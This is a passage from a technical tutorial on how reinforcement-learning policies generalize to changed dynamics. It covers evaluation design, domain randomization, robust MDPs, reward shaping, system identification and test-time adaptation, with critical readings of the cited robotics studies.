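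Smirnov and colleagues used random actions in simulators whose exact probabilities they knew. A trained policy visits different states, so the experimenter has to measure headroom again on that policy's data.

### A filled-in plan for the heavy mug

The plan below is for a simulated arm whose usual mug weighs 300 grams. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The arm can shelve heavier and lighter mugs without retraining |
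| Part that changes | Dynamics, through the mug's mass; same image, possibly different behaviour |
| Kept the same | Mug's shape and colour, camera, lighting, starting positions, controller, reward, time limit |
| Training settings | 200–400 g at grip friction 0.8; grip friction 0.5–0.8 at 300 g |
| Interpolation | 250 g and 350 g at friction 0.8 |
| New combination | 400 g at friction 0.5 |
| Extrapolation | 100 g and 900 g at friction 0.8 |
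| Reference agents | Same network and amount of training, one trained at each test setting |
| What the policy receives | Camera images and joint angles, but not mass or friction; memory cleared after each attempt |
| Data from the test settings | None before the test; no updates to the network |
| Headroom check | Predict the next state with and without the mass, on states the policy visits |
| Measurements | Mugs shelved in 400 attempts per setting, for each of five training runs; time and cause of each failure |
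| Scope of the result | These masses and this arm; no claim about new mug shapes or new arms |

At a success rate of 60%, 400 attempts give a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points for one training run. Comparing the five runs shows how much the result depends on randomness in training, which more attempts with a single policy cannot show.

### Signs of a flawed test

**Several physical factors change together.** *DreamSAC* (2026) separates some of its tests well, with new camera angles in one group and a single change of gravity, friction or mass in another. For two of its walking tasks, however, torso mass, joint damping and friction all vary at once, and training uses the lower 80% of the range. The paper concludes from good results on these tasks that its agent learned the underlying form of the dynamics. But a policy can also do well just beyond its training range because its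 old actions still work, as they do on a ledge with a 2% slip rate.

Changes to observations and changes to actions have no common scale, so their sizes are hard to compare. Gu and colleagues trained a simulated running robot without noise, then added random noise in testing. In Wibowo and colleagues' table of the results, the return fell from 5,751 to 901 with noise of 0.1 in the observations, and to 3,790 with noise of 0.1 in the actions. Because 0.1 may be a large error in one and a small error in the other, these results don't show that the robot is generally more sensitive to bad sensors than to bad motors. The comparison would be more useful if it tested several sizes of each change, chosen from errors that occur on the real machine.

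The first episodes after a change need their own scores, because averaging them with earlier episodes hides failures. Wibowo and colleagues define the immediate impact of a change as the difference between the last score before it and the first score after it. In their grid experiments, each score is an average over the latest 50 episodes. One new episode can move that average by at most 0.02, so even an agent that fails immediately appears to lose almost nothing.

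*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* recommends tracking performance over time while the agent acts, because single estimates can hide overfitting. If a report gives only a final success rate of 60% for the arm, readers can't tell whether it dropped the other 40% of heavy mugs at the first pull or lost its grip near the shelf. An engineer would investigate those two failures differently.

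## Training over a range of dynamics

A robot arm that drops heavy mugs because it trained only on light ones could train on heavy mugs as well. Domain randomization applies this idea by training one policy across many versions of a simulator. The aim is for the real system to fall within the range covered in training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls domain randomization the dominant way of dealing with the mismatch between simulators and reality.

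### How domain randomization works

Training over a range of dynamics is older than deep reinforcement learning. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) describes a forerunner in robust control, where engineers drew a fixed sample of possible systems at the start and designed one controller for the whole sample. Domain randomization usually draws a new system for every episode. Roboticists popularized it around 2017, when Tobin and colleagues varied the look of simulated scenes, and in 2018 Peng and colleagues applied it to physics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing among the method's later successes.

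A recent humanoid project shows the procedure in detail. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained walking policies for TOCABI, a robot 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. They first set the simulator to their best estimate of the real robot, using measurements and the manufacturer's data. For their domain-randomization baseline, they then chose what to vary: ground friction, the mass and centre of mass of each body part, three properties of the motors, sensor noise, the delay before a command takes effect, and random pushes. Body-part masses, for example, ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the estimate, and delays from 0 to 10 milliseconds. Training ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. (Designers can also randomize the shape of the robot's body.)

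Drawing parameters independently can produce impossible systems, such as a heavy mug that is as easy to spin as a light one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends preserving plausible dependencies between parameters.

The last step is to widen the range as the policy improves. According to *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large variations can make training diverge, so its method starts widening the ranges only once the agent's success rate is high enough. OpenAI's 2019 project to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand used a similar method, automatic domain randomization, which widens the range whenever the policy succeeds.

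### The average case and the worst case

Write J(π, T) for the expected return of policy π under dynamics T. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average over the simulators it draws:

max over π of E[J(π, T)].

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones, 𝒯, and scores each policy by its return under the worst of them:

max over π of min over T in 𝒯 of J(π, T).

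The robot in the earlier example cannot tell whether the floor is dry or wet. The ledge earns 7.29 when the floor is dry and −2.63 when it is wet, while the detour earns 6 in both cases. The detour is better under the robust objective because 6 is higher than the ledge's worst case of −2.63. If the two floors are equally common, the detour is also better under the average objective. With either objective, the robot earns 1.29 less on every dry day than it would by taking the ledge.

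The two objectives lead to different routes only when wet floors are rare. If a share q of the floors is dry, the ledge averages 7.29q − 2.63(1 − q), which is more than the detour's 6 once q exceeds 0.87. The robust objective doesn't depend on q, so the detour would still be its best route if only one floor in a million were wet.

The average objective can therefore produce the wrong policy for a floor that training covered. If the designer draws slip rates evenly between 0.01 and 0.04, the ledge averages 6.27 and the robot learns to take it. At 0.04, however, the ledge earns only 5.29, less than the detour. The designer has to choose how often each slip rate comes up as well as the highest and lowest rates.

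*Robust Successor Features* describes worst-case analysis as overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. A compromise is to average over only the worst part of the range. If one floor in ten is wet, the ledge has a higher average than the detour across all floors. But half of the worst fifth of floors are wet, so the ledge's average there is 2.33, which is lower than the detour's.

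### What makes robust MDPs hard to solve

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that robust MDPs lack several convenient properties of ordinary ones. Even with only two possible sets of dynamics, the best policy may need memory, because early outcomes can reveal which set applies. Memory would hardly help at the ledge, since the agent gets its first clear sign of water when it falls. Computing the worst-case return of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every uncertainty set.

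Most algorithms avoid this difficulty by assuming rectangularity. In its strictest form, this assumption means that the worst-case transition probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. The algorithm can then work one step at a time, finding the worst possible outcome distribution for each action and then picking the action that does best under these distributions.

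The rectangularity assumption can make a policy too cautious. A light mug tips over easily, and a heavy one is hard to lift. Under rectangularity, the same mug may be light when the gripper bumps it and heavy when the arm lifts it, so the policy prepares for a combination that no real mug has. Domain randomization keeps the mug's weight the same throughout an episode.

### Training against an adversary

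For large problems, researchers approximate the worst case during training. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second agent to disturb the first, for example by pushing it. EPOpt trains on the sampled simulators in which the policy currently does worst.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, compared both methods with domain randomization, the standard algorithm PPO, and their own method, RAPO. RAPO keeps a collection of simulators and gives more weight to those in which the policy does badly, up to a set limit. With no extra weight, this is an ordinary average, and with unlimited weight, it approaches the worst case. A small shift in weight can change a decision. If one floor in ten is wet, raising the wet floor's weight from 10% to just over 13% makes the robot take the detour. RAPO also trains a network that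 gives bad outcomes more weight at individual steps.

In their harder task, a simulated drone had to carry a load on a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test outside that range doubled both maximums and the strength of random disturbances. The errors below are the load's distance from the set path, counting only flights that did not crash.

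| Method | Crashes outside the range (%) | Error outside the range (cm) | Error inside the range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40 | 18.2 | 7.5 |
| Domain randomization | 12 | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16 | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| RAPO | 0 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Domain randomization lost almost no accuracy inside the training range and prevented most of the crashes outside it. EPOpt and RARL were less accurate inside the range and crashed more often than domain randomization, so focusing on bad cases does not guarantee more safety. RAPO did best outside the range without losing accuracy inside it, but needs more computation per step.

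The crash rates are imprecise. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. If RAPO did fly 20 times without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 14%. The test also changed the load, the cable and the disturbances together, so it doesn't show which of them each method could handle.

### Too narrow or too wide

Cha and colleagues trained the humanoid with three sets of ranges and compared how closely it followed a commanded forward speed. The table lists some of the ranges, with mass and friction as multiples of their estimated values.

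| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of body parts | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Ground friction | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay (ms) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–15 |
| Error in forward speed (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

The middle setting did best and the narrow setting did worst. Cha and colleagues attribute the loss from very wide ranges to conservative behaviour. The test probably included some unfamiliar physics, because the reference figure is the same as the one they report for MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used in training. That makes the narrow setting's result less surprising than it would be if the test had exactly matched the centre of the training range. Sideways speed and turning hardly depended on the range, so checking only those would have given a designer no reason to prefer one setting.

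The two mistakes look different in test scores. A policy trained on too narrow a range scores well on the expected system, but its score drops sharply outside that range. An overcautious policy scores about the same everywhere, but lower than a specialist on the expected system. At the ledge, a robot trained only on dry floors has a generalization gap of 9.92 when the floor is wet. A robot trained equally on both has a gap of zero, and its loss of 1.29 on the dry floor shows up only in a comparison with an agent trained on that floor alone.

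A low score on the expected system can also mean that the wider range was harder to learn. If longer training or a larger network raises the score, caution was not the only cause. In the ledge example, neither would help, because a policy that cannot observe the water cannot score both 7.29 on the dry floor and 6 on the wet one.

*GzDRL* (2026) shows why policies trained with fixed and randomized dynamics should both be tested on the expected system. It trained a simulated drone to balance a pendulum, either with fixed physics or with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the randomized policy averaged a score of 643 and the fixed one 440. During training, the randomized policy had scored lower, 398 against 428, which the paper interprets as more conservative learning. But the policies trained under different physics, so comparing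 their training scores doesn't show how much caution lowers performance. The fixed policy also scored no lower in the varied tests than in training. The randomized policy may have been better with or without variation, and testing both on the unvaried drone would show whether it was.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises measuring the important quantities first and randomizing only over what remains uncertain. If weighing the mugs shows that they are all between 280 and 320 grams, training on mugs of up to 900 grams gains nothing and may slow the arm down.

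### When training without the noise works better

Training an agent on the exact dynamics it will meet in deployment may not give the best result. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) named this phenomenon after a tennis player who practises indoors, without wind, before an outdoor match. They built 60 variants of the Atari games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with different layouts, opponents and amounts of noise.

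To add noise, they first listed every state the game could reach and calculated the probability of each transition. Before each game, they drew a random number δ for every possible next state and changed its probability from p to

(|S|p + δ) / (|S| + Σδ),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all next states. Multiplying p by |S| keeps the normal moves likely even in a large game. The noise also makes some transitions possible that the original rules forbid, such as a ghost landing somewhere it could not have walked to.

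Bono and colleagues then compared two kinds of agent on the noisy game, those trained on that game and those trained on the clean version. They trained 500 agents of each kind for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results. In several Pac-Man layouts, and in Pong and Breakout, the agents trained on the clean game scored higher. The same happened with more natural changes. For example, agents trained with randomly moving Pac-Man ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. There were exceptions, such as the Pac-Man layout v2 with randomly moving ghosts, where training on the noisy game worked better.

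To look for the reason, Bono and colleagues measured the share of state-action combinations that only one of the two agents had tried during training. This share was larger on average when the clean-trained agent lost, and when it won, the two agents had mostly tried the same combinations. These agents mainly used tables with a separate entry for each combination, so they learned nothing about combinations they never tried.

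This better explains when clean training does little harm than why it helps. By definition, no policy can beat the best policy for the noisy game on that game, so the agents that trained there must have failed to find it, perhaps because noisy outcomes make it harder to tell which actions are good. At the ledge, a learner that keeps trying to cross reaches the goal in 96% of attempts on the dry floor but only 41% on the wet one, so it sees less of the far end when the floor is wet. But training only on the dry floor would still teach it the wrong route. The indoor effect is most plausible where noise makes learning harder without changing which action is best. Bono and colleagues also caution that they studied only Atari games and mostly classical learning methods, so the result is weak evidence about robots controlled by neural networks.

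### Changing the reward instead of the environment

Some developers cannot vary the training environment. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that learns to find weaknesses in computer networks. The developer can record everything in a private test network, but a client might let the program run on a copy of its live network and return only a score, to protect sensitive details. Domain randomization needs the states and actions from every environment it trains on, so it cannot use the client's network.

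The GERS method changes the reward in the one environment the designer controls. Suppose the robot can train only on the dry floor. If the designer subtracts 0.4 for each attempted step along the ledge, the average value of the crossing falls by 1.58 to 5.71, so the robot learns to take the detour without ever encountering water. The designer would know from scores on wet floors that this penalty helps.

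GERS automates the search for such changes. It adds a weighted sum of the state and action variables to the original reward. In each round, a search algorithm proposes 60 sets of weights, and PPO trains one policy with each. GERS then computes each policy's average score under the original reward in 25 validation environments, whose physics the agent never trains on. The search uses these scores to propose new weights, and the best policy becomes the starting point for the next round.

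Usaratniwart and colleagues tested GERS on four simulated bodies, scaling two physical quantities, such as mass and friction, to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. With domain randomization, agents could train directly on the validation environments. The table shows average returns over five runs in 100 new environments.

| Task | PPO, one environment | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
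| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS had higher averages than plain PPO on all four tasks, and higher averages than domain randomization on two. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, but five runs per method were too few for any to be. With that many runs, the smallest possible p-value from the test is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. GERS reached the smallest possible p-value against PPO on the inverted pendulum and Hopper, so its worst run on each of those tasks beat PPO's best.

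It is less clear that the new rewards caused the improvement. GERS keeps the best of 60 policies in every round, and that selection could raise the score even with the original reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. A full search of 100 rounds also takes about 490 million training steps, compared with 50 million for domain randomization, and needs scores from 600,000 validation episodes. A client with a real network would be unlikely to agree to that many episodes. When the researchers raised the physical quantities to as much as 4.5 times normal, the policies mostly coped when one value was outside the training range but did much worse when two were.

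### Effects the simulator leaves out

A designer can randomize only what the simulator represents. Aljalbout and colleagues list many effects that simulators often omit or simplify, including bending links, play in the gears, worn parts, heat, and hidden filters in a motor's controller. Another example is the battery, whose voltage can drop when a robot accelerates hard, weakening the motors just when the robot needs more power. Randomizing motor strength once per episode covers a robot whose motors are always weak, but not one whose motors weaken under load.

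Cha and colleagues describe this limit mathematically. Changing a parameter of a simulated robot has the same effect as adding torque at its joints (for a walking robot, these include imaginary joints between its body and the ground). The simulator's equations determine how that torque can depend on the robot's movement. If the real robot differs from the simulated one in a way those equations don't allow, no choice of parameters reproduces the difference, so widening the range doesn't help.

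They tested this by adding springs to the simulated humanoid's joints, a change that was not part of any policy's training. They compared domain randomization with two alternatives. The first, based on earlier work, applies random forces to half of the simulated robots. The second, their own method, gives half of the robots a small neural network that converts the robot's current state into extra torques. The network's weights are drawn at random each episode. The table shows the average forward speed in metres per second when the commanded speed was 0.8.

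| Test | Domain randomization | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected robot | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Highest joint damping and friction | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs in the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

With springs, the domain-randomized robots stopped making progress or fell. Random networks helped most, although the policy trained with them also lost more than half its speed. The domain-randomization baseline was already slow on the expected robot, averaging 0.42 m/s against a steady command of 0.8 m/s, so it may have been performing poorly even without the springs. That average implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s, nearly twice the 0.201 m/s in the comparison of ranges, so the two tests probably differed in some way.

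Tests on the physical robot provide clearer evidence. On an ordinary laboratory floor, policies from all three methods walked about equally well. Cha and colleagues then fitted heavier feet and extra batteries and had the robot walk on a gym mat six centimetres thick. Every domain-randomized policy fell, some policies trained with random forces succeeded, and every policy trained with random networks got across. Training with random networks had not included a soft mat, but it had exposed the policies to forces that changed with the robot's own movements. This approach has limits too, since the designer still sets a maximum torque, and Cha and colleagues still randomized the delay separately.

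Nobody can list in advance every effect a simulator is missing, so Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe for moving a policy out of simulation ends with testing it on the real system, adjusting the simulator and retraining. Engineers can also train a model on the differences between simulated and real movements and use it to correct the simulator. Both methods need data from the real system, so the resulting policy is no longer zero-shot for that system.

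## Working out the new dynamics while acting

A robot can also collect data about the real system while it works, as the arm does when it senses how slowly a heavy mug rises. A policy that uses this data to work out the mug's weight can, in principle, lift each mug almost as well as a policy trained for that weight, whereas a policy trained by domain randomization without memory has to treat every mug alike.

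### Why limited training hides part of the task

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that agents need this ability even in tasks where nothing seems to be hidden. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so it learns to rely on the map. But it has seen too few maps to be sure of reading a new one correctly, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would have been better.

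More generally, many possible environments fit the same training data and differ only in contexts the agent has not met. Write P(M | D) for the probability of environment M given training data D. Ghosh and colleagues define an epistemic POMDP, in which each episode draws an environment from this distribution, keeps it until the episode ends, and does not reveal it to the agent. If the prior beliefs behind P(M | D) are right, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this POMDP:

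E[J(π, M)], with M drawn from P(M | D).

The policy that generalizes best is therefore the best policy for a partially observable problem. It usually needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in.

In the ledge example, suppose the shine of a floor always reveals its slip rate. The task is then fully observed, and a robot that trained on thousands of floors could learn to infer the slip rate from the shine. A robot that trained on only three floors would still be unsure about a fourth. If the water is invisible, more training floors would not help. Whether the robot has trained on too few floors or the water is invisible, it reaches the start square without knowing the slip rate and has to make the same decision.

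Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. DQN learned to repeat the same guess for a given picture, which works on familiar pictures but can fail forever on a new one. Suppose the agent thinks a new picture is 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat. An agent that remembers its guesses can try "shirt" and then "coat", losing 0.2 points on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and loses 0.8 points on average.

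*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter article on the same work, adds the example of an agent that sees a whole maze from above. If the agent misjudges the route and walks into a wall, its view stays the same, so a policy without memory walks into the wall again.

Ghosh and colleagues approximated the best policy by training four policies on overlapping samples of 200 Procgen levels, with a penalty for disagreeing, and combining them. The combined policy beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. This supports their account of the problem but only partly tests the remedy, because the combined policy has no memory, so it cannot learn from its mistakes during an episode. The levels also differ mainly in layout and appearance, not in physics.

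### Paying for evidence at the ledge

Suppose again that half of all days at the ledge are wet, with a slip rate of 0.2 instead of 0.01, and that the robot can't see the water. It can take test steps on a patch of the same floor beside the start, well away from the pit, but each one reduces its reward by 0.01. The robot still earns 6 by always taking the detour and would earn 6.65 if it knew the slip rate, so learning the rate can add at most 0.65.

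The robot might take a fixed number of test steps and then use the ledge only if it never slipped:

| Test steps | Chance of no slip, dry floor | Chance of no slip, wet floor | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 5.15 |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 6.02 |
| 20 | 82% | 1.2% | 6.28 |
| 40 | 67% | 0.01% | 6.03 |

With 20 tests, the robot takes the ledge on 82% of dry days and 1.2% of wet days. Its average return before costs is

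½[6 + 0.818 × 1.29] + ½[6 − 0.0115 × 8.63] = 6.48,

and the tests cost 0.20, which leaves 6.28.

With five tests, the same rule does worse than never testing. A third of wet floors pass, and crossing one loses 8.63 compared with the detour. By Bayes' rule, five clean steps lower the probability of a wet floor from 50% to 26%, and the ledge is then worth only 4.75. The robot needs nine clean steps to bring the probability below 13%, where the ledge becomes the better route. With 40 tests, the robot almost never crosses a wet floor, but it loses 0.40 to testing and often slips once on a dry floor and wrongly rules out the ledge.

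Stopping at the first slip avoids most of the tests on wet days and raises the return of the 20-test rule to 6.36. That is more than half of what perfect information would be worth.

A robot that knew the slip rate would never take a test step, whatever the rate was. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are wrong in every one of the possible environments. If a policy always receives the true slip rate during training, testing the floor doesn't increase its return, so it doesn't learn to test, and adding an estimator afterwards doesn't teach it to. A policy with memory that trains without the slip rate can learn to test, because testing does increase its return.

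### Estimating physical parameters

System identification, the most direct way to use such evidence, estimates hidden physical parameters from actions and their outcomes. In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) built an early version for deep reinforcement learning. They trained one policy in simulators with many different physical parameters and gave it the true values as inputs. They then trained a second network to estimate those values from the last few states and actions. At test time, the estimates replace the true values as inputs to the policy.

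Their first attempt worked badly because the estimator was trained only on the movements of a policy that was given the true parameters. In use, a small error in the estimate made the policy move in ways the training data didn't cover, which made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues fixed this by running the simulator with the true parameters while the policy acted on the estimated ones, then training the estimator on the resulting movements. After three to five rounds, the policy and estimator together did nearly as well as a policy given the true values. They were tested only in simulation, on tasks such as swinging up a pole and throwing a block.

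Engineers can also identify a system before the job starts. They record the real robot's movements, then search for the simulator parameters that best reproduce them:

θ̂ = the θ that minimizes Σ ‖f(s, a; θ) − s′‖²,

where f is the simulator's prediction of the next state. A policy can then train in the corrected simulator.

A close match does not guarantee correct parameters. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, illustrate the difficulty with a single moving object:

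x′ = x + θu − φv + noise.

Here u is the push, v is the speed, θ is how far a push moves the object and φ is how strongly its motion is damped. Suppose every recorded push is twice the current speed. The object then moves 0.8v per step both when θ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2 and when θ = 0.6 and φ = 0.4. Pushing harder doesn't help, because the speed rises in proportion. To tell the two cases apart, the robot must either push the object from rest, where a push of 1 moves it by 0.5 or 0.6, or let it coast.

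Shin and colleagues score planned movements by how well they separate the parameters. The Fisher information matrix, I, measures how much small parameter changes alter the recorded motion. The information about θ that remains after allowing for uncertainty about φ is

S = I_θθ − I_θφ² / I_φφ.

In the example, S is zero however hard the robot pushes. Their method looks for a sequence of movements in which each parameter has a distinct effect at some point. In simulations that included a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a small drone, the method reduced the error in the estimated parameters by an average of 39.6% compared with the best earlier method. For safety, they did not change the robot's policy, only the commands it received, such as how fast to walk.

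### Learning from the last half-second

An agent may not need the parameters themselves if it can infer how they should change its behaviour. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to walking robots, using a method called rapid motor adaptation.

Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, a network receives 17 numbers that describe the robot's surroundings and body, including ground friction, load and motor strength. It compresses them into eight numbers, which the walking policy receives along with the robot's current state. Reinforcement learning trains the network and the policy together, so the eight numbers come to represent whatever is useful for walking. In the second phase, another network learns to estimate those eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second of movement. As in Yu and colleagues' method, this network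 trains on walks in which the policy uses the network's own imperfect estimates.

On the real robot, a 12-kilogram machine called the A1, the estimator updates the eight numbers ten times a second while the policy issues joint commands 100 times a second. Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation:

| Information the policy uses | Successful walks (%) |
|---|---|
| Eight numbers computed from the true values | 76.2 |
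| Eight numbers estimated from recent movement | 73.5 |
| None (domain randomization) | 62.4 |
| Estimates of the physical parameters themselves | 56.5 |
| Eight numbers tuned on data from the test system | 41.7 |

Robots that estimated the eight numbers got most of the benefit of knowing the true values. Robots that estimated the physical parameters instead walked slightly farther on average than the domain-randomized ones, which had no information about the parameters, but fell sooner. Kumar and colleagues argue that identifying the parameters exactly is harder than the task requires. If two combinations of parameters have the same effect on the robot, the same eight numbers can represent both.

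The test favoured methods that adapt quickly, because it redrew the physical parameters at random about once a second. This also meant that it was not a contextual MDP in the usual sense. The method in the last row used 40,000 samples to tune its eight numbers, and the conditions changed many times while it did so.

Kumar and colleagues also had the A1 cross an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet, and it succeeded in 90% of runs. In one run they examined closely, the estimated numbers shifted soon after the first slip and stayed shifted while the robot regained its rhythm. The policy never had to learn to test the ground, because each step of normal walking already provides evidence about it. The robot at the pit gets no such evidence unless it deliberately takes test steps.

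### World models that infer the context

An agent that plans with a world model can use the same kind of evidence to improve its predictions. Röder and colleagues built DALI, the method behind the ball-and-cup results, on DreamerV3. DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. DALI adds a context encoder that turns recent observations and actions into a short vector z. The encoder learns by helping to predict the next observation, with the training error

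‖o′ − f(o, a, z)‖².

The vector can reduce this error by carrying information missing from the current observation and action, such as the strength of gravity. It adds little if the current observation already reveals the hidden parameter, a situation that Smirnov and colleagues measure as low predictive headroom.

DreamerV3 already has a recurrent memory, but that memory has to track the ball's movement as well as the hidden physics. Röder and colleagues prove that a short window of experience can be enough to identify the context. The proof assumes that the effects of past states fade quickly and that the agent's movements make different contexts distinguishable. They acknowledge that slow dynamics or poor exploration can break these assumptions.

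In the hardest ball-and-cup tests, DALI scored 0.37 with numerical sensor readings, while DreamerV3 trained by domain randomization scored about 0.20. With camera images, the scores were 0.27 and 0.14. When only gravity or only string length was outside its training range, DALI scored 0.68 with numerical readings and the domain-randomized agent scored about 0.45. The difference was much smaller for the walking robot outside the training ranges, where DALI scored 0.78 and the domain-randomized agent scored 0.75. The encoder therefore helped most where the domain-randomized agent scored poorly.

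To see what the vector encoded, Röder and colleagues changed one of its numbers and generated new predictions. The predicted ball swung faster and rose less, as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger. The timing of a pendulum's small swings depends on the ratio of string length to gravity, so it can't be used to separate the two. The agent may not need to separate them for this task, but an engineer shouldn't read that number as a measurement of gravity.

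### Correcting a belief after each attempt

The encoders above produce an estimate directly from history, without checking whether it explains what happened. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) adds that check in a method called SCOUT. For example, the robot might have to pick up a bar whose weight is off-centre. If it grips the bar in the wrong place, the bar tilts, and the direction and size of the tilt show where to grip next, whereas a reward of zero would show only that the attempt had failed.

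SCOUT has a policy and a dynamics model that share a belief vector, q. After each attempt, the following steps update the belief:

1. The dynamics model f uses q to predict a compressed description of the outcome of the action a from the observation o.
2. An encoder, E, computes the same kind of description from the actual outcome, o′.
3. Gradient descent adjusts q to reduce the average error over all attempts so far, ‖f(q, a, o) − E(o′)‖².
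4. The policy uses the new q to choose the next action.

All the network weights stay fixed. q starts from the same value for each new object, so it works like memory, and the method is still zero-shot if a series of attempts counts as one episode.

Better predictions do not automatically lead to better actions, so Li and colleagues train the network so that its belief updates help the policy. In simulation, they give the network a history that includes failed attempts, update q as above, and measure how well the policy then predicts the correct next action. They adjust all the weights and the starting value of q to reduce the error in that action.

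The table shows the average number of attempts before success, over 400 trials per task. In the first three tasks the hidden property varies continuously, and in the last two it has only two possible values. The version with a history encoder has the same type of policy as SCOUT and receives the same past attempts, but computes its estimate in one pass. The PEARL-style version combines evidence from past attempts into a probability distribution over the hidden property.

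| Task | No adaptation | PEARL-style | History encoder | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a brick | 6.39 | 5.03 | 3.92 | 3.37 |
| Push a bar | 7.95 | 4.51 | 4.65 | 4.14 |
| Pick up a bar | 4.96 | 4.89 | 3.36 | 2.83 |
| Open a box | 2.41 | 2.24 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Turn a faucet | 2.22 | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.54 |

Using past attempts accounts for most of the improvement over no adaptation, and correcting the belief adds a smaller gain. There was little left to gain on the faucet, because even perfect elimination takes 1.5 attempts on average when two options are equally likely.

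Correction made a larger difference for doors that look the same but open in different directions. Within 20 steps, SCOUT fully opened 97% of them, against 68% with the history encoder and 61% with no adaptation. SCOUT's success rate was 83% with one gradient step per update instead of five. Li and colleagues attribute the history encoder's weaker result to the longer histories in this task. Five gradient steps took about 0.05 seconds, which is fast enough to run between attempts but slower than a walking robot's control cycle.

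The belief seems to represent an object's physics, not just its appearance. Li and colleagues updated it on one door and then used it, unchanged, on a differently shaped door that opened the same way. The policy's top-ranked actions went in the right direction 91% of the time, compared with 89% after updating on the second door and 26% with no update. With SCOUT, a physical robot needed an average of 2.2 attempts to pick up an uneven bar and 2.9 to push it, compared with 3.3 and 5.6 without adaptation.

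SCOUT was less efficient when hidden properties had values it had not trained on. Li and colleagues divided the range of each property into five segments, trained on the first, third and fifth, and tested on the others. Picking up the bar took 4.6 attempts in the untrained segments and 2.3 in the trained ones. The untrained segments lie between trained ones, so this tested interpolation, which is usually easier than extrapolation.

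SCOUT also learns to make the best next attempt rather than run the most informative test. This suits gripping a bar, because the robot can try again after a failure. At the pit, however, the best first attempt is the detour, which reveals nothing about the ledge.

### Updating the world model

If a short vector can't express the change, an agent can update the world model's weights. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that has three parts. A visual encoder turns each camera image into a compact description, a predictor estimates how actions will change that description, and a reward head estimates how much progress a described scene represents. To choose an action, the agent compares many possible action sequences by their predicted rewards. During use, JEPA-TTT trains only the predictor, to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual descriptions,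 so it needs no rewards from the new system.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on eight changes in four simulated environments. One change made every command move the agent at a right angle to the intended direction. Another delayed commands by one step and applied them along the wrong axes. The images, the goal and the list of commands stayed the same, so these tests changed only the dynamics. The agent practised for 500 episodes after each change.

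| Method | Best average score |
|---|---|
| World model without updates | 0.267 |
| AdaJEPA, which updates the model but resets it after each episode | 0.297 |
| PPO, trained further with the true rewards | 0.307 |
| JEPA-TTT | 0.678 |

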